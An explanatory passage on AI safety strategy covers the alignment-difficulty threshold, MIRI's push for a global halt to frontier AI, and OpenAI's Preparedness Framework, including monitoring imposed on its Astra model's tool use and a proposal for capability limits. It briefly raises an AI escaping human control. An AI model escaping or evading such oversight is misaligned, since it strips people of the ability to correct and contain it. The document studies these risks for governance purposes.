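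A bit adds much more to the chance of survival in the middle of the curve than at either end. Averaging log-odds over the possible results of a gamble can also mislead. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe plan would raise it to 2%, while a risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 5% or lower it to 0.1%. The risky plan gives a better overall chance of survival, 2.55%, but on average it lowers the log-odds by about half a bit, while the safe plan raises them by about one bit. Working out each plan's overall chance of survival before converting it to log-odds avoids this mistake.

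Yudkowsky called his attitude "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts his goal for the sake of argument but objects to this framing, because it could demotivate people and make them less likely to achieve the goal.

### If the threshold is far out of reach

The case for extra research is weak if the threshold lies far beyond what people can do in time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the difficulty of alignment is between 1 and 10,000 units, as in the earlier example, and a 95% chance that it is vastly greater. Doubling the effort then adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success. A campaign that raised the chance of a lasting halt to AI development by 1 percentage point would do more to prevent a disaster.

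For reasons like this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its priorities in 2024 and now puts policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it says nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

MIRI admits that persuading governments won't be easy. Nobody knows how much work a worldwide halt would take, so the argument from unknown difficulty applies to campaigning too. A halt might also have a threshold. If it covered nine of the ten leading developers, the tenth could still build the dangerous system, though perhaps later than it would have with competitors close behind.

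Research and a pause can also support each other. A pause gives researchers more time, which helps most if a longer effort could reach the threshold. Research can help a campaign for a pause by giving governments better evidence of the danger. *How hard a problem is alignment* recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying time. But it argues that a pause would be the only rational course if there were clear evidence that alignment belongs at the hard end of Olah's scale.

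### How companies turn evidence into decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a powerful model. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. In May 2026 the company published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

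OpenAI applied this rule to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical. That level means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By acting as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level, OpenAI in effect set its cutoff at a fairly low probability of danger.

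The first version of the framework had four levels, including Low and Medium, and OpenAI was willing to release models at either of those two. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regrets losing them because they helped people discuss how close a model was to being dangerous, even if they arguably made no difference to any decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Two people could therefore agree on a model's capabilities and still disagree about whether the rule allows its release.

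Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that these varied a lot in scope, thresholds and enforceability. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and society could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned AI could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

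They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing evenly among ten options. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this number is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore treat a model the same as a much more dangerous one.
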